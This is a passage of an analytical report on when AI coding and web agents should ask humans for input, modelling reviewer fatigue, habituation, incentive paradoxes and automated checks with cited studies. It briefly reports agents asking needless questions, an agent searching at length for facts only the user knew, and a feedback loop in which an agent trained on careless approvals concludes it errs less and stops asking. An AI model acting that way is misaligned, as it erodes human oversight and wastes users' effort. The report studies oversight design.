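Correlation neglect matters in this direction only if the agent weighs the answer instead of obeying it. Language models have their own problems weighing evidence. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials in which twelve models received proposed answers from sources such as tools and users. The models accepted a wrong answer more readily if they had already found it plausible, so wrong answers that matched a model's own typical errors did more damage than equally frequent random ones. A person who shares an agent's misconceptions may therefore be a worse adviser than one who makes just as many mistakes of other kinds.

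Telling the model to discount repeated evidence isn't a reliable remedy. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models three reports from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from the same source should count as much as three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one if they are copies.

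Shao and colleagues then told the models to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their probability estimates became less accurate. The instruction hurt Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were independent and helped it when they were copies. An agent that gets the same answer from three people on one team would therefore need to know how much of their information came from the same place to judge how much to discount their agreement.

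## Does a more competent agent ask less?

A more competent agent asks less only if fewer of its decisions lie above the threshold for asking. Competence doesn't change that threshold, even though an agent that knows more has less to learn from a person's answer.

In the folder example, with L at 200 minutes and c at 4, the threshold is 0.12 if the person is wrong 10% of the time. Suppose the agent's error probabilities range evenly from zero to twice their mean, m. The ask rate is then

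1 − e*/(2m),

or zero if 2m is no larger than e*. At a mean of 0.2, for example, the probabilities run from 0 to 0.4. The threshold is 30% of the way along that range, so the agent asks about the other 70% of its decisions.

| Mean error probability | Ask rate | Average error probability when it asks | Net minutes saved per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% | 0.26 | 28 |
| 0.10 | 40% | 0.16 | 8 |
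| 0.06 | 0% | – | – |

The ask rate falls faster as the agent improves. Halving the mean error from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the ask rate from 70% to 40%, and reducing the error by another 0.04 lowers it to zero. At that point the agent still gets six decisions in a hundred wrong, but it is never uncertain enough for this person's answer to be worth 4 minutes.

### Accuracy and self-knowledge

A lower average error doesn't guarantee fewer questions. Suppose two agents are each wrong on 10% of their decisions. The first has an error probability of 0.10 on every decision, which is below the threshold, so it never asks. The second has an error probability of 0.42 on a fifth of its decisions and 0.02 on the rest, so it asks about that fifth. Over a hundred decisions, the first loses 2,000 minutes on average. The second loses 320 on the decisions it makes alone and 480 on those it asks about, or 800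 in total. Each question saves it a net 60 minutes compared with deciding alone.

These could be two versions of one model. The older version makes most of its mistakes on a fifth of its decisions but can't identify which fifth, so its best estimate of the error probability is 0.10 for every decision. The newer version can identify that fifth and asks about those decisions, which raises the ask rate from zero to 20%. The ask rate would rise just as much if the older version were slightly less accurate, with an error probability of 0.11 on every decision.

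Accurate self-knowledge never makes the basic rule perform worse. On each decision, the agent's expected loss is the smaller of eL and hL + c. This loss rises in a straight line with e up to the threshold and is flat beyond it. Spreading the error probabilities further apart around the same average therefore lowers the average loss or leaves it unchanged.

Better self-knowledge can raise or lower the ask rate, though. An agent that assumes an error probability of 0.20 on every decision asks about all of them. If it learns that the probability is really 0.60 on a fifth of them and 0.10 on the rest, it asks only about that fifth. For an agent that starts out knowing only its average error probability, self-knowledge can add questions if that average is below the threshold for asking and remove them if it is above.

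Real agents seem to have some of this self-knowledge. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test. It gave nine models 74 web browser tasks, first in the original wording and then as simulated users with different backgrounds might phrase them. On tasks such as booking or sending something, agents asked the simulated users a question in 31% of runs if they had also failed the original version, and in 26% if they had succeeded. On tasks that involved finding information, the figures were 7.5% and 2.9%. The agents therefore asked slightly more often where they were weaker.

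Models also differ in how readily they ask for help at a given level of confidence. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that all seven models in its main experiment sought help more often when they were less confident. But even when the score penalty for waiting for help outweighed any possible gain, they still asked on 20.3% to 96.2% of questions. So a difference in ask rates between two models is weak evidence about which is more accurate.

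### The questions that remain

As an agent improves, it stops asking about easy cases first. The person may also struggle with the hard cases that remain. To see the effect, suppose the difficulty of a case, x, ranges evenly from 0 to 1. The agent's error probability is 2mx and the person's is 0.2x, so the person is still wrong 10% of the time on average. With c/L at 0.02, the agent should ask when

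(2m − 0.2)x > 0.02.

| Agent's mean error probability | Ask rate if the person is wrong 10% of the time on every case | Ask rate if the person does worse on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.12 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.11 | 45% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 0% |

In the last column, the agent asks more at first because the person is nearly always right about easy cases, so even a small doubt justifies a question. The ask rate then falls sharply. At a mean error of 0.11, the agent asks nothing, because the person's advantage is too small to justify a question even on the hardest case. A company could see questions decline only modestly over several generations of a model and then suddenly stop. Rare errors can also make reviewers less alert, which would make the questions stop earlier.

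Questions about the user's wishes and permission are different, because the person stays reliable however good the agent becomes. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons why Claude Code stopped work:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
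| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A more capable agent could run more tests itself and make better guesses about what the user prefers. But it can't issue its own credentials or give itself permission, and the need for one or the other accounts for 23% of the stops.

When only the user has the missing information, a better agent may ask more, because part of being competent at such tasks is noticing that something is missing. *MultiVerse* (2026) tests twelve models on tasks across several online services. Some requests omit a detail that only a simulated user knows, such as the new time of a family dinner. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest success rate over the whole benchmark, consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts at these tasks. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 47.7%. Across all the models, attempts succeeded 50.5% of the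 time with a reply from the user and 4.7% of the time without one.

GPT-6 Astra also asked the most in Li and colleagues' experiment, in 53.5% of runs on booking and sending tasks and 23.0% on information tasks. It met only 43% of the original requirements when simulated users rephrased them, while Grok 4.6, which asked in fewer than 3% of runs, met 49%. Some of the gap is due to the scoring, which counted stops that the user had requested as failures. But the questions were also poorly chosen, as only 24% across all the models were about a requirement the user had left out.

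The answers were unreliable too. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question in every run didn't improve its performance. In *MultiVerse*, by contrast, human reviewers found that the simulated user had followed its guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations. A question isn't worth asking if the answer is likely to be wrong, however competent the agent is.

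A model that asks more often doesn't necessarily ask better questions. When Gulati and colleagues let models choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked a total of 89 questions in 100 sessions, with at least one question in 52% of them. Claude asked less often, never more than once in a session, and got better results, although other differences between the models could explain this.

### Questions per decision, per task and per hour

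People tend to give better agents harder work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27% over that period. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and otherwise operating software rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in a live system is often worse than a failed bug fix, so the stakes probably rose too.

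A more competent agent can still ask as often as before, or more often, if its users give it harder tasks with higher stakes. In the first table, reducing an agent's mean error from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers its ask rate from 70% to 40%. Suppose its users then give it tasks that have ten times the stakes and are hard enough to bring its mean error back to 0.2. If a question still takes 4 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.102 and the ask rate rises to 74.5%, which is higher than before the agent improved.

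Longer tasks fail more often. The Decoder reports that when customers used Claude through Anthropic's API, it succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that would take a person under an hour and about 45% of those that would take over five hours. But longer tasks have more decisions to get wrong, so the lower success rate doesn't show that each decision was harder. If a task had five times as many equally difficult decisions, and any mistake ruined it, success would fall from 60% to about 8%.

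The length of tasks also matters for how we count questions. Multiplying the ask rate (questions per decision) by the number of decisions in a task gives questions per task, and dividing that by the task's duration gives questions per hour. The three can move in different directions:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per task | 20 | 100 |
| Hours per task | 1 | 2 |
| Questions per decision | 0.10 | 0.05 |
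| Questions per task | 2 | 5 |
| Questions per hour | 2 | 2.5 |

The newer agent asks half as often per decision, but its user gets more questions. Someone running four copies at once would get 10 an hour. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who works this way, usually with three or four Claude Code sessions open in parallel.

Newer models may also need fewer steps for the same task. According to *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), GPT-5.4 used an average of 24.4 tool operations, such as reading a file or running a command, on tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol used 12.8. If each model asked one question per task, GPT-5.6 Sol would ask nearly twice as many questions per operation (0.078 versus 0.041), but the user would get the same number of questions.

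In real usage data too, questions can be rare per action but fairly common per session. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The agents used a dedicated question tool 8,601 times in about 2 million actions, which is only about 4 questions per thousand actions but nearly one for every two sessions.

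### How often deployed agents ask

Several studies track Claude Code over time. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) compares Anthropic staff's transcripts from February and August 2025. Anthropic's February 2026 study adds later figures for staff and for all users. Baumann and colleagues provide independent data for most of 2026.

| Measure | Users | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
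| Human turns per transcript | Anthropic staff | Feb to Aug 2025 | 6.2 to 4.1 |
| Longest run of actions without human input | Anthropic staff | Feb to Aug 2025 | 9.8 to 21.2 |
| Human interventions per session | Anthropic staff | Aug to Dec 2025 | 5.4 to 3.3 |
| Length of a turn at the 99.9th percentile | All users | Oct 2025 to Jan 2026 | under 25 to over 45 minutes |
| Turns with a clarifying question | Open-source developers | Jan to Sept 2026 | stable at about 3% |

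Only the last row directly measures how often the agent asked, and it shows no clear trend. The staff figures do look like the effect of competence. Between February and August 2025, people intervened less even though the average difficulty of their tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Between August and December, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

The rate may have stayed flat because Claude asked less about any given decision but took on more decisions. Over roughly the same months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Alternatively, Claude's tendency to ask may barely depend on its competence. Baumann and colleagues found that agents asked in 6.8% of turns when writing code but in 2.7% when explaining or testing it, so a change in the type of work could change the overall rate even if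 the agent stayed the same.

The 3% figure is also uncertain. Baumann and colleagues note that it is much lower than the figure in Anthropic's data. They seem to count only uses of the question tool, so they probably miss questions that Claude writes as ordinary text at the end of a turn.

Turn length is an even less direct measure, because a turn can end when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted, and a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn. Anthropic notes that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas capability alone should have produced sudden jumps. It suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. This is plausible, but users may also need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out the jumps.

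How much an agent does between human inputs also depends on who is using it. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, while the number of users doubled in about a month. Anthropic thinks likely causes were the new users and a return to work projects after the holidays. Its later study found that a typical prompt from a novice set off about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert. The gap remained after adjusting for the type of work, its value and the model family. The same agent can therefore appear more independent because its users know more about the task.

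Product defaults can have a larger effect than any of these. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval prompts with an automated check as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, but this increase is weak evidence about competence. Baumann and colleagues saw no comparable change in clarifying questions through September, probably because the new default removes requests for permission but not questions about what the user wants.

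The software around a model can also change whether it asks. On one *MultiVerse* task, GPT-5.6 Sol ran with a minimal set of instructions and tools, asked the user for a missing detail and got it. Inside OpenClaw, an agent program for consumers, the same model made more than 150 tool calls in each run, searching for information that only the user had.

To isolate the effect of competence, researchers would need to run successive versions of a model on the same tasks, in the same product and with the same person or simulated user answering. They would also need to record how often each version was wrong when it didn't ask, since a model could ask less because its judgment improved or because it became overconfident. Even then, a new version may ask more because its developer trained it to. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

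## How does frequent asking weaken the human's answers?

People get tired, bored and busy, so a reviewer may be less likely to catch a mistake on the hundredth question of the day than on the first. This report has so far assumed that the catch rate stays the same. If it falls as the questions pile up, an agent can ask so often that the person catches fewer mistakes in total.

### The best number of questions

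Suppose an agent ranks a day's actions from riskiest to safest and asks about the top n. Let R(n) be the expected harm in those n actions, and d(n) the person's average catch rate on a day with n questions. The person then prevents d(n)R(n) of harm. One more question raises R(n), because it covers another action, but it lowers d(n). Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives

R′(n)/R(n) = −d′(n)/d(n).

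The left side is the proportional gain in harm covered, and the right side is the proportional loss of attention. The agent should stop asking when the two are equal.

As an illustration, let R be the total expected harm in the day's actions and d₀ the catch rate of a fresh reviewer, and suppose

R(n) = R[1 − exp(−n/20)] and d(n) = d₀ exp(−n/40).

The first question covers about 5% of the harm, and each later one covers a little less than the one before. Every question takes about 2.5% off the catch rate. Writing x for exp(−n/20), the stopping condition becomes

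x / [20(1 − x)] = 1/40,

so x = 1/3 and n = 20 ln 3, or about 22.

| Questions (n) | Share of harm covered | Catch rate as a share of d₀ | Harm caught as a share of d₀R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 88% | 20% |
| 10 | 39% | 78% | 31% |
| 22 | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| 40 | 86% | 37% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 8% | 8% |

As the agent asks more questions, the amount of harm caught rises and then falls. Asking ten questions catches almost as much harm as asking forty, and asking a hundred catches less than asking five.

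If we replace the 20 with r and the 40 with a, the best n is r ln(1 + a/r). A smaller r means the agent is better at picking out its riskiest actions. Lowering r from 20 to 5 halves the best n from 22 to 11, yet the person prevents more harm, catching 68% of d₀R instead of 38%.

The downward slope also depends on how far attention can fall. If the catch rate never dropped below half of d₀, the best n would be about 44, and the person would catch 59% of d₀R. At a hundred questions they would still catch 54%, so asking too many questions would make little difference.

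### The hidden cost of a question

The rules in earlier sections apply to each case separately, so they don't account for how a question affects later answers. To estimate this effect, suppose the day's actions could do as much harm as the burden of asking 1,000 questions, and a fresh reviewer catches 80% of mistakes.

| How the agent decides | Questions asked | Harm prevented, minus the cost of asking |
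|---|---|---|
| Case by case, assuming a fresh reviewer | 74 | 49 |
| Case by case, using the reviewer's actual catch rate | 49 | 166 |
| Counting the effect on the other questions | 20 | 287 |

The second agent has an exact measure of the person's fatigue but still asks more than twice as often as it should. At 20 questions, the person prevents about 307 units of harm. One more question reduces that by 2.5%, or 7.7 units, in addition to the 1 unit lost by asking the question itself. The total loss is nearly nine times that 1 unit, so c in the asking threshold should be larger by the same factor. If several agents share one person, each also uses up attention that the others need.

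### A simulated reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found an inverted U in a simulation built on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Turan labeled 42 of them safe and 83 dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should be blocked. A set of rules and a language model, Claude Haiku, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The system asked a simulated reviewer about every action scoring at or above a chosen threshold.

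This reviewer made no mistakes until they reached their capacity, which was 10, 25 or 50 reviews. Each review after that lowered their reliability by 2 percentage points, until it reached 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best ask rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
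| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this decline in reliability rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledged that the inverted U follows from the assumption. The simulation gives an idea of the size of the effect on a concrete list of actions. When Turan ignored fatigue and counted the worst kind of miss as 50 times as bad as a needless question, the best policy was to ask about almost everything.

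The best ask rates were high for a system meant to spare its reviewer work, partly because Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and two thirds of the actions on the list were dangerous. The risk scores were also poor at separating safe actions from dangerous ones, so the system could catch every dangerous action only by asking about nearly every safe one too. In ordinary work, where dangerous actions are much rarer, the best ask rate would probably be far lower.

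It also isn't clear which actions the reviewer should have caught. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles, and it labeled 87 of them safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious role.

### Fatigue

People become less accurate when they work for too long without rest. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built this into a system that sends some images to a human and lets an AI classify the rest. As the human receives more images, their simulated accuracy rises briefly while they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. It recovers before the next session.

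The system learned to save the human for images where human help would improve accuracy most. On one set of images, its accuracy, averaged over different ways of splitting the work, was 71.7 with a human who tired quickly, compared with 67.5 for the best method that assumed the human's accuracy was constant. The gap was smaller with a human who stayed accurate, 79.7 to 77.3.

The only human data in the study come from a 1997 experiment on reading mammograms. Over 100 readings in a row, radiologists' rate of correctly recalling patients fell from 78% to 66%, with no warm-up. This decline is much slower than in the worked example, and if a reviewer's catch rate fell at this pace, the best number of questions would be 69 instead of 22. With 100 questions, the reviewer would catch 84% of d₀R, compared with 86% with 69.

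So ordinary fatigue probably can't produce a steep inverted U within a hundred questions. An agent's user may tire faster than a radiologist because the questions interrupt other work, but other causes would have to explain most of a drop to 8%.

### Missing what is rare

A well-rested reviewer can still miss a mistake because they have stopped expecting one. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on institutions that review large volumes of AI output, summarizes earlier research showing that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a disproportionate share of them.

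When an agent asks more often, a smaller share of its questions involve mistakes, because it has already asked about its riskiest actions. In the worked example, each question covers about 4% of the day's harm on average over the first ten questions, but only 1% over a hundred. Asking only about risky actions would fix this, and planting a few deliberate errors might too, because they give the reviewer something to find. A break wouldn't help, because the reviewer would come back to the same long run of harmless requests.

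An agent that becomes more competent creates the same problem even if it doesn't ask more often. If one in five of its questions used to contain a mistake and now only one in fifty does, the person will probably read them less carefully.

### When not checking is reasonable

A reviewer may also decide that a request isn't worth reading, and be right. Let k be the effort of a proper check and ℓ the reviewer's own loss if a mistake gets through. If the proposal has a chance e of being wrong, and a check always reveals a mistake, the reviewer should check only when

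eℓ > k, or e > k/ℓ.

This is the same kind of rule the agent uses, except that ℓ may be much smaller than L. Suppose a check takes 4 minutes, and a wrong deletion would lose the company 200 minutes but the reviewer only 50. Based on their own loss, the reviewer should check when the chance of error is above 8%, but the company would want them to check whenever it is above 2%.

Consider the agent with ninety easy decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, and ten hard ones, each with a 30% chance. If it asks only about the hard ones, the reviewer reads every request, and the questions cover 3 of the 3.9 mistakes expected in a hundred decisions. If it asks about all hundred and the requests look alike, the average chance of error is 3.9%. That is below 8%, so the reviewer approves everything unread and catches nothing. The agent could add up to 31 easy questions to the ten hard ones and the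 reviewer would still read them all. Adding one more would make the catch rate drop suddenly to zero, without any fatigue or lapse of judgment on the reviewer's part.

If the agent showed how likely each action was to be wrong, the requests wouldn't all look alike, and the reviewer could read the ten that mattered and skip the rest. Existing prompts often make this difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, though approving it allows whatever the script contains. Of the 290 reports it analyzed, 31 involved uninformative prompts like this. In 80, actions went through because users had turned on automatic approval, which leaves even the agent's riskiest actions unread. Some users preferred this to answering hundreds of prompts per session.

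Under this rule, making a check easier has the same effect as raising the reviewer's loss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a choice that weighs the effort of checking against its benefit, and recommends interfaces that make evidence easy to obtain. It also notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions apply to an agent's actions.

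*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the arithmetic on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts written by another AI. Each lookup counted as 3 minutes, a full check of a draft took nine lookups, and an error that got through counted as 10 hours. A full check was therefore worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 minutes out of 600) contained an error.

The AI reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, though not exactly as the theory predicted. A single lookup found about a third of the planted errors, twice as many as a random lookup would have found. By the same arithmetic, one well-aimed lookup is worthwhile once the error rate reaches about 1.6%, so it can make sense when a full review doesn't. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, who may be worse at knowing where to look.

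### Busy reviewers check less

The effort of checking includes the delay to everything else the person has to do. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose members review AI drafts while more tasks wait in line. The reviewer should check a draft only if its chance of error exceeds

θ/(κK),

where θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. The cost θ isn't fixed, because a minute spent on one draft delays every task behind it, and the delay is worse when the line is long.

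Bartolucci and Vivo compare a normal workload with one that contains more risky drafts. Risky drafts need more review and cause more rework, so the queue grows and θ rises from 0.43 to 1.32. This raises the chance of error needed to trigger a check from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of error would therefore be checked under the normal workload but not under the riskier one. Even a draft with a 50% chance of error would get about 13 minutes of review, down from 46.

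The reviewer in this model limits checking because more of it would delay other work too much to be worthwhile, not because of tiredness or carelessness. An agent that sends all its questions during a busy hour may therefore get worse answers than one that spreads the same number out.

Patent examiners show a similar pattern in real data. Naito cites research on promotions that give examiners less time per application. After such a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito generalizes that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs can't exceed the reviewer's available time. For example, a person with an hour to spare can answer 15 questions that need 4 minutes each, but would have only 36 seconds per question if asked 100.

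Outside a laboratory, these mechanisms are hard to tell apart. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their experience predicted the change better than the date did, so improvement in the agents is unlikely to explain all of it. Approval of human-written code in those projects fell over the same period.

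The study interprets this as habituation under a growing workload. But an experienced reviewer might also have learned that this code seldom needed changes. The approval and comment figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they don't show how many defects the reviewers missed.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive as agents improve

Under the rule above, a reviewer stops checking once the chance of error falls below k/ℓ, even if the company would still benefit from a check. With the figures above, the reviewer skips checks that would benefit the company whenever the chance of error is between 2% and 8%. The company can try to prevent this by paying reviewers for accuracy, but the required payment rises as the agent improves.

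Suppose the company pays W for each correct result. A check that always finds mistakes raises the chance of a correct result by e, so the reviewer will make the effort only if eW > k, or

W > k/e.

If checking a result takes $1 worth of effort, the payment W has to exceed $10 when the agent is wrong 10% of the time, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. The company also has to pay W for nearly every result, because nearly every result is correct.

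Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human–AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e. More complicated schemes, including spot checks, still require unlimited pay as e approaches zero if they reward only the accuracy of the results.

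The proof rules out fines. A fine would be cheaper for the employer because a careful reviewer would rarely pay it. But if the agent is wrong once in a thousand times, the fine would have to exceed $1,000 to make a check that costs the reviewer $1 worthwhile, and few employees would accept a fine that large.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists ways companies might respond to the paradox: delay adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also suggests making inspection faster and easier, which lowers k.

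Bastani and Cachon's work is also a reason to prefer AI with predictable weak spots, because people can concentrate on those. If the agent with ninety easy and ten hard decisions asks about all of them, and the reviewer can't tell which are hard, W has to exceed $1/0.039, or about $26, and the payments total roughly $2,560. If it asks only about the hard ones, W has to exceed $3.33, and the payments total $33.

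Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors and pay the reviewer a bonus for catching them. The reviewer's reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants instead of how many the AI makes. In their simplest example, effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of items with planted errors multiplied by the bonus. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the bonus is worth 10, effort is 0.5. The reviewer then also catches half of the AI's real mistakes, however rare they are.

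Planted errors could also help the agent that asks about all hundred decisions. Adding five would raise the average chance of error from 3.9% to about 8.5%, just enough to make each request worth reading if the reviewer loses as much by missing a planted error as by missing a real one. But planted errors take up attention like any other question, and they work only if the reviewer can't recognize them. Asking only about the ten hard decisions would be simpler.

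Effort can also fall when nobody is paid for accuracy. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a firm trying to find its best project. The AI succeeds with probability E, and an employee succeeds with a probability equal to their effort. If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI fails, so a better AI gives them less reason to try.

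In the simplest worked case, the employee's effort is 1 − E, where E is the AI's chance of success. If the employee wants the same project as the firm, they always find it when working alone. With an AI that succeeds half the time, their effort halves, and the chance that at least one of them finds the project drops to 75%. With an AI that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance is 91%, which is still worse than having no AI. The case is extreme, because few employees would be perfect on their own. But it explains why a firm might deliberately choose a less reliable AI, or even one biased towards projects that the employee dislikes.

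When the employee would prefer a different project from the one the AI picks, they work harder if they have the final say. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time and its choice is worth half as much to the employee as their own favorite, their effort is 0.6 when they decide and 0.2 when the AI does. This complicates the earlier argument that an agent should weigh a person's answer instead of obeying it, because someone who expects to be overruled may put less thought into the answer.

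People also have to guess how reliable the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds this to the incentive models by making workers' effort depend partly on mistaken beliefs about what the AI can do. A reviewer who thinks the agent is wrong 1% of the time, when it is actually wrong 10% of the time, will skip checks that would be worthwhile.

### Losing the skill to check

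The person's ability to judge the agent's work may also decline over months or years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, which argues that operators get less practice as a system takes over more of their work, so they are least prepared when something unusual requires them to step in. Mitchell and colleagues describe developers who lose touch with the code they have to review and struggle to fix even simple problems.

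Much of the evidence in this position paper comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation. The paper gives good reasons to expect some loss of skill, but it doesn't estimate how quickly people who review agents lose it.

In the attention model, lost skill lowers d₀, the catch rate of a fresh reviewer. Halving d₀ halves the harm caught at every n but, if we ignore the direct burden of questions, leaves the best n at 22. Rest won't restore d₀, and neither will asking fewer questions, which saves attention but leaves the person even less involved in the work. Asking more probably wouldn't help much, because approving a database migration gives little practice in carrying one out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI.

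Their other proposals mostly address the reviewer's attention. They suggest letting the agent act alone within set limits, scheduling breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and grouping related actions into one review. Grouping ten actions turns ten interruptions into one, though the reviewer still has to read all ten.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge the results, while an agent's supervisor has to follow a plan as it unfolds and authorize each step. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The code review data partly support this reply, because reviewers with more experience left fewer comments. But they may have commented less because they had learned which code was safe to approve, which would be the kind of adaptation the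 objection predicts.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop if developers train agents on people's approvals. Suppose an agent is wrong 5% of the time, and its tired reviewer rejects a fifth of the wrong proposals and none of the right ones. The reviewer would reject only 1% of all proposals. An agent that estimated its error rate from these rejections would put it at 1%, and if it asked only when that estimate was above 2%, it would stop asking.

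Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An agent that asks less often because of a long run of approvals may therefore be relying on answers people gave without reading the requests.

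## What if the agent can look further or use an automated check instead?

In the basic rule, an agent that doesn't ask has to act on what it already knows. Most agents can also read a log, run a test, wait for more evidence or submit the action to an automated reviewer. Asking then has to beat the best of these options as well as acting at once:

hL + c < min(eL, A),

where A is the expected loss from the best alternative. In the folder example, acting loses 20 minutes on average and asking loses 10. Suppose reading an access log takes 1 minute and leaves a 4% chance of error. That loses 0.04 × 200 + 1, or 9 minutes, so the agent shouldn't ask, even though its error probability of 0.10 is twice the asking threshold.

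Lowering A can only shrink the set of decisions where asking is best. Better logs, tests and automated reviewers therefore reduce the ask rate, even with the same agent and person. This assumes that the agent picks only one option and that the improvement doesn't make asking more valuable. But agents can often combine options, in which case a better alternative sometimes leads to more questions.

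The simplest combination is to check the log first and ask only if that fails. If the log answers the question with probability s, the average loss is 1 + 10(1 − s) minutes. When s is above 10%, this is better than asking immediately. If the log answers the question in half of cases, the agent asks half as often and the average loss falls from 10 minutes to 6.

### Searching again or asking

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that can search more than once. In its running example, an agent is buying supplies for a manager and doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. Earlier orders may contain the answer, but each failed search makes this less likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has about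 a 21% chance.

In the worked case, each period of delay costs 1, a search costs 0.1 and the manager's time to answer costs 1. The manager is available in half of all periods, so the expected wait is two periods. Sending the question also adds a cost for interrupting the manager.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next succeeds | Highest interruption fee at which to ask now |
|---|---|---|
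| 0 | 30% | 1.60 |
| 1 | 21% | 3.06 |
| 2 | 14% | 5.96 |
| 3 | 8% | 11.72 |
| 4 | 4% | 23.00 |
| 5 | 2% | 46.13 |
| 6 | 1% | 93.07 |

The agent should therefore ask at once if the fee is 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

The last two rows follow the same logic as the access log. The agent should search again if

(chance of success) × (fee + 3) > 1.1.

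If the search succeeds, the agent avoids the fee, the 1 for the manager's answer and the 2 for the expected wait. Trying the search costs 0.1, plus 1 for another period of delay.

Under this rule, the agent could ask at the start only if the fee were below 0.67. The true limit is 1.60, because the agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Whenever the manager is unavailable, the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed. The fee doesn't affect this decision, because the agent has already paid it.

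### Why other work can make an agent ask sooner

An agent with other work to do can continue it while waiting for a human to answer, whereas a search would delay the work.

Suppose the fee is 1 and a single search shows whether the records contain the answer, which they do half the time. The other costs stay the same.

| Remaining work | Cost of searching first | Cost of asking first | Chance that the manager has to answer |
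|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 | 50% |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 | 75% |

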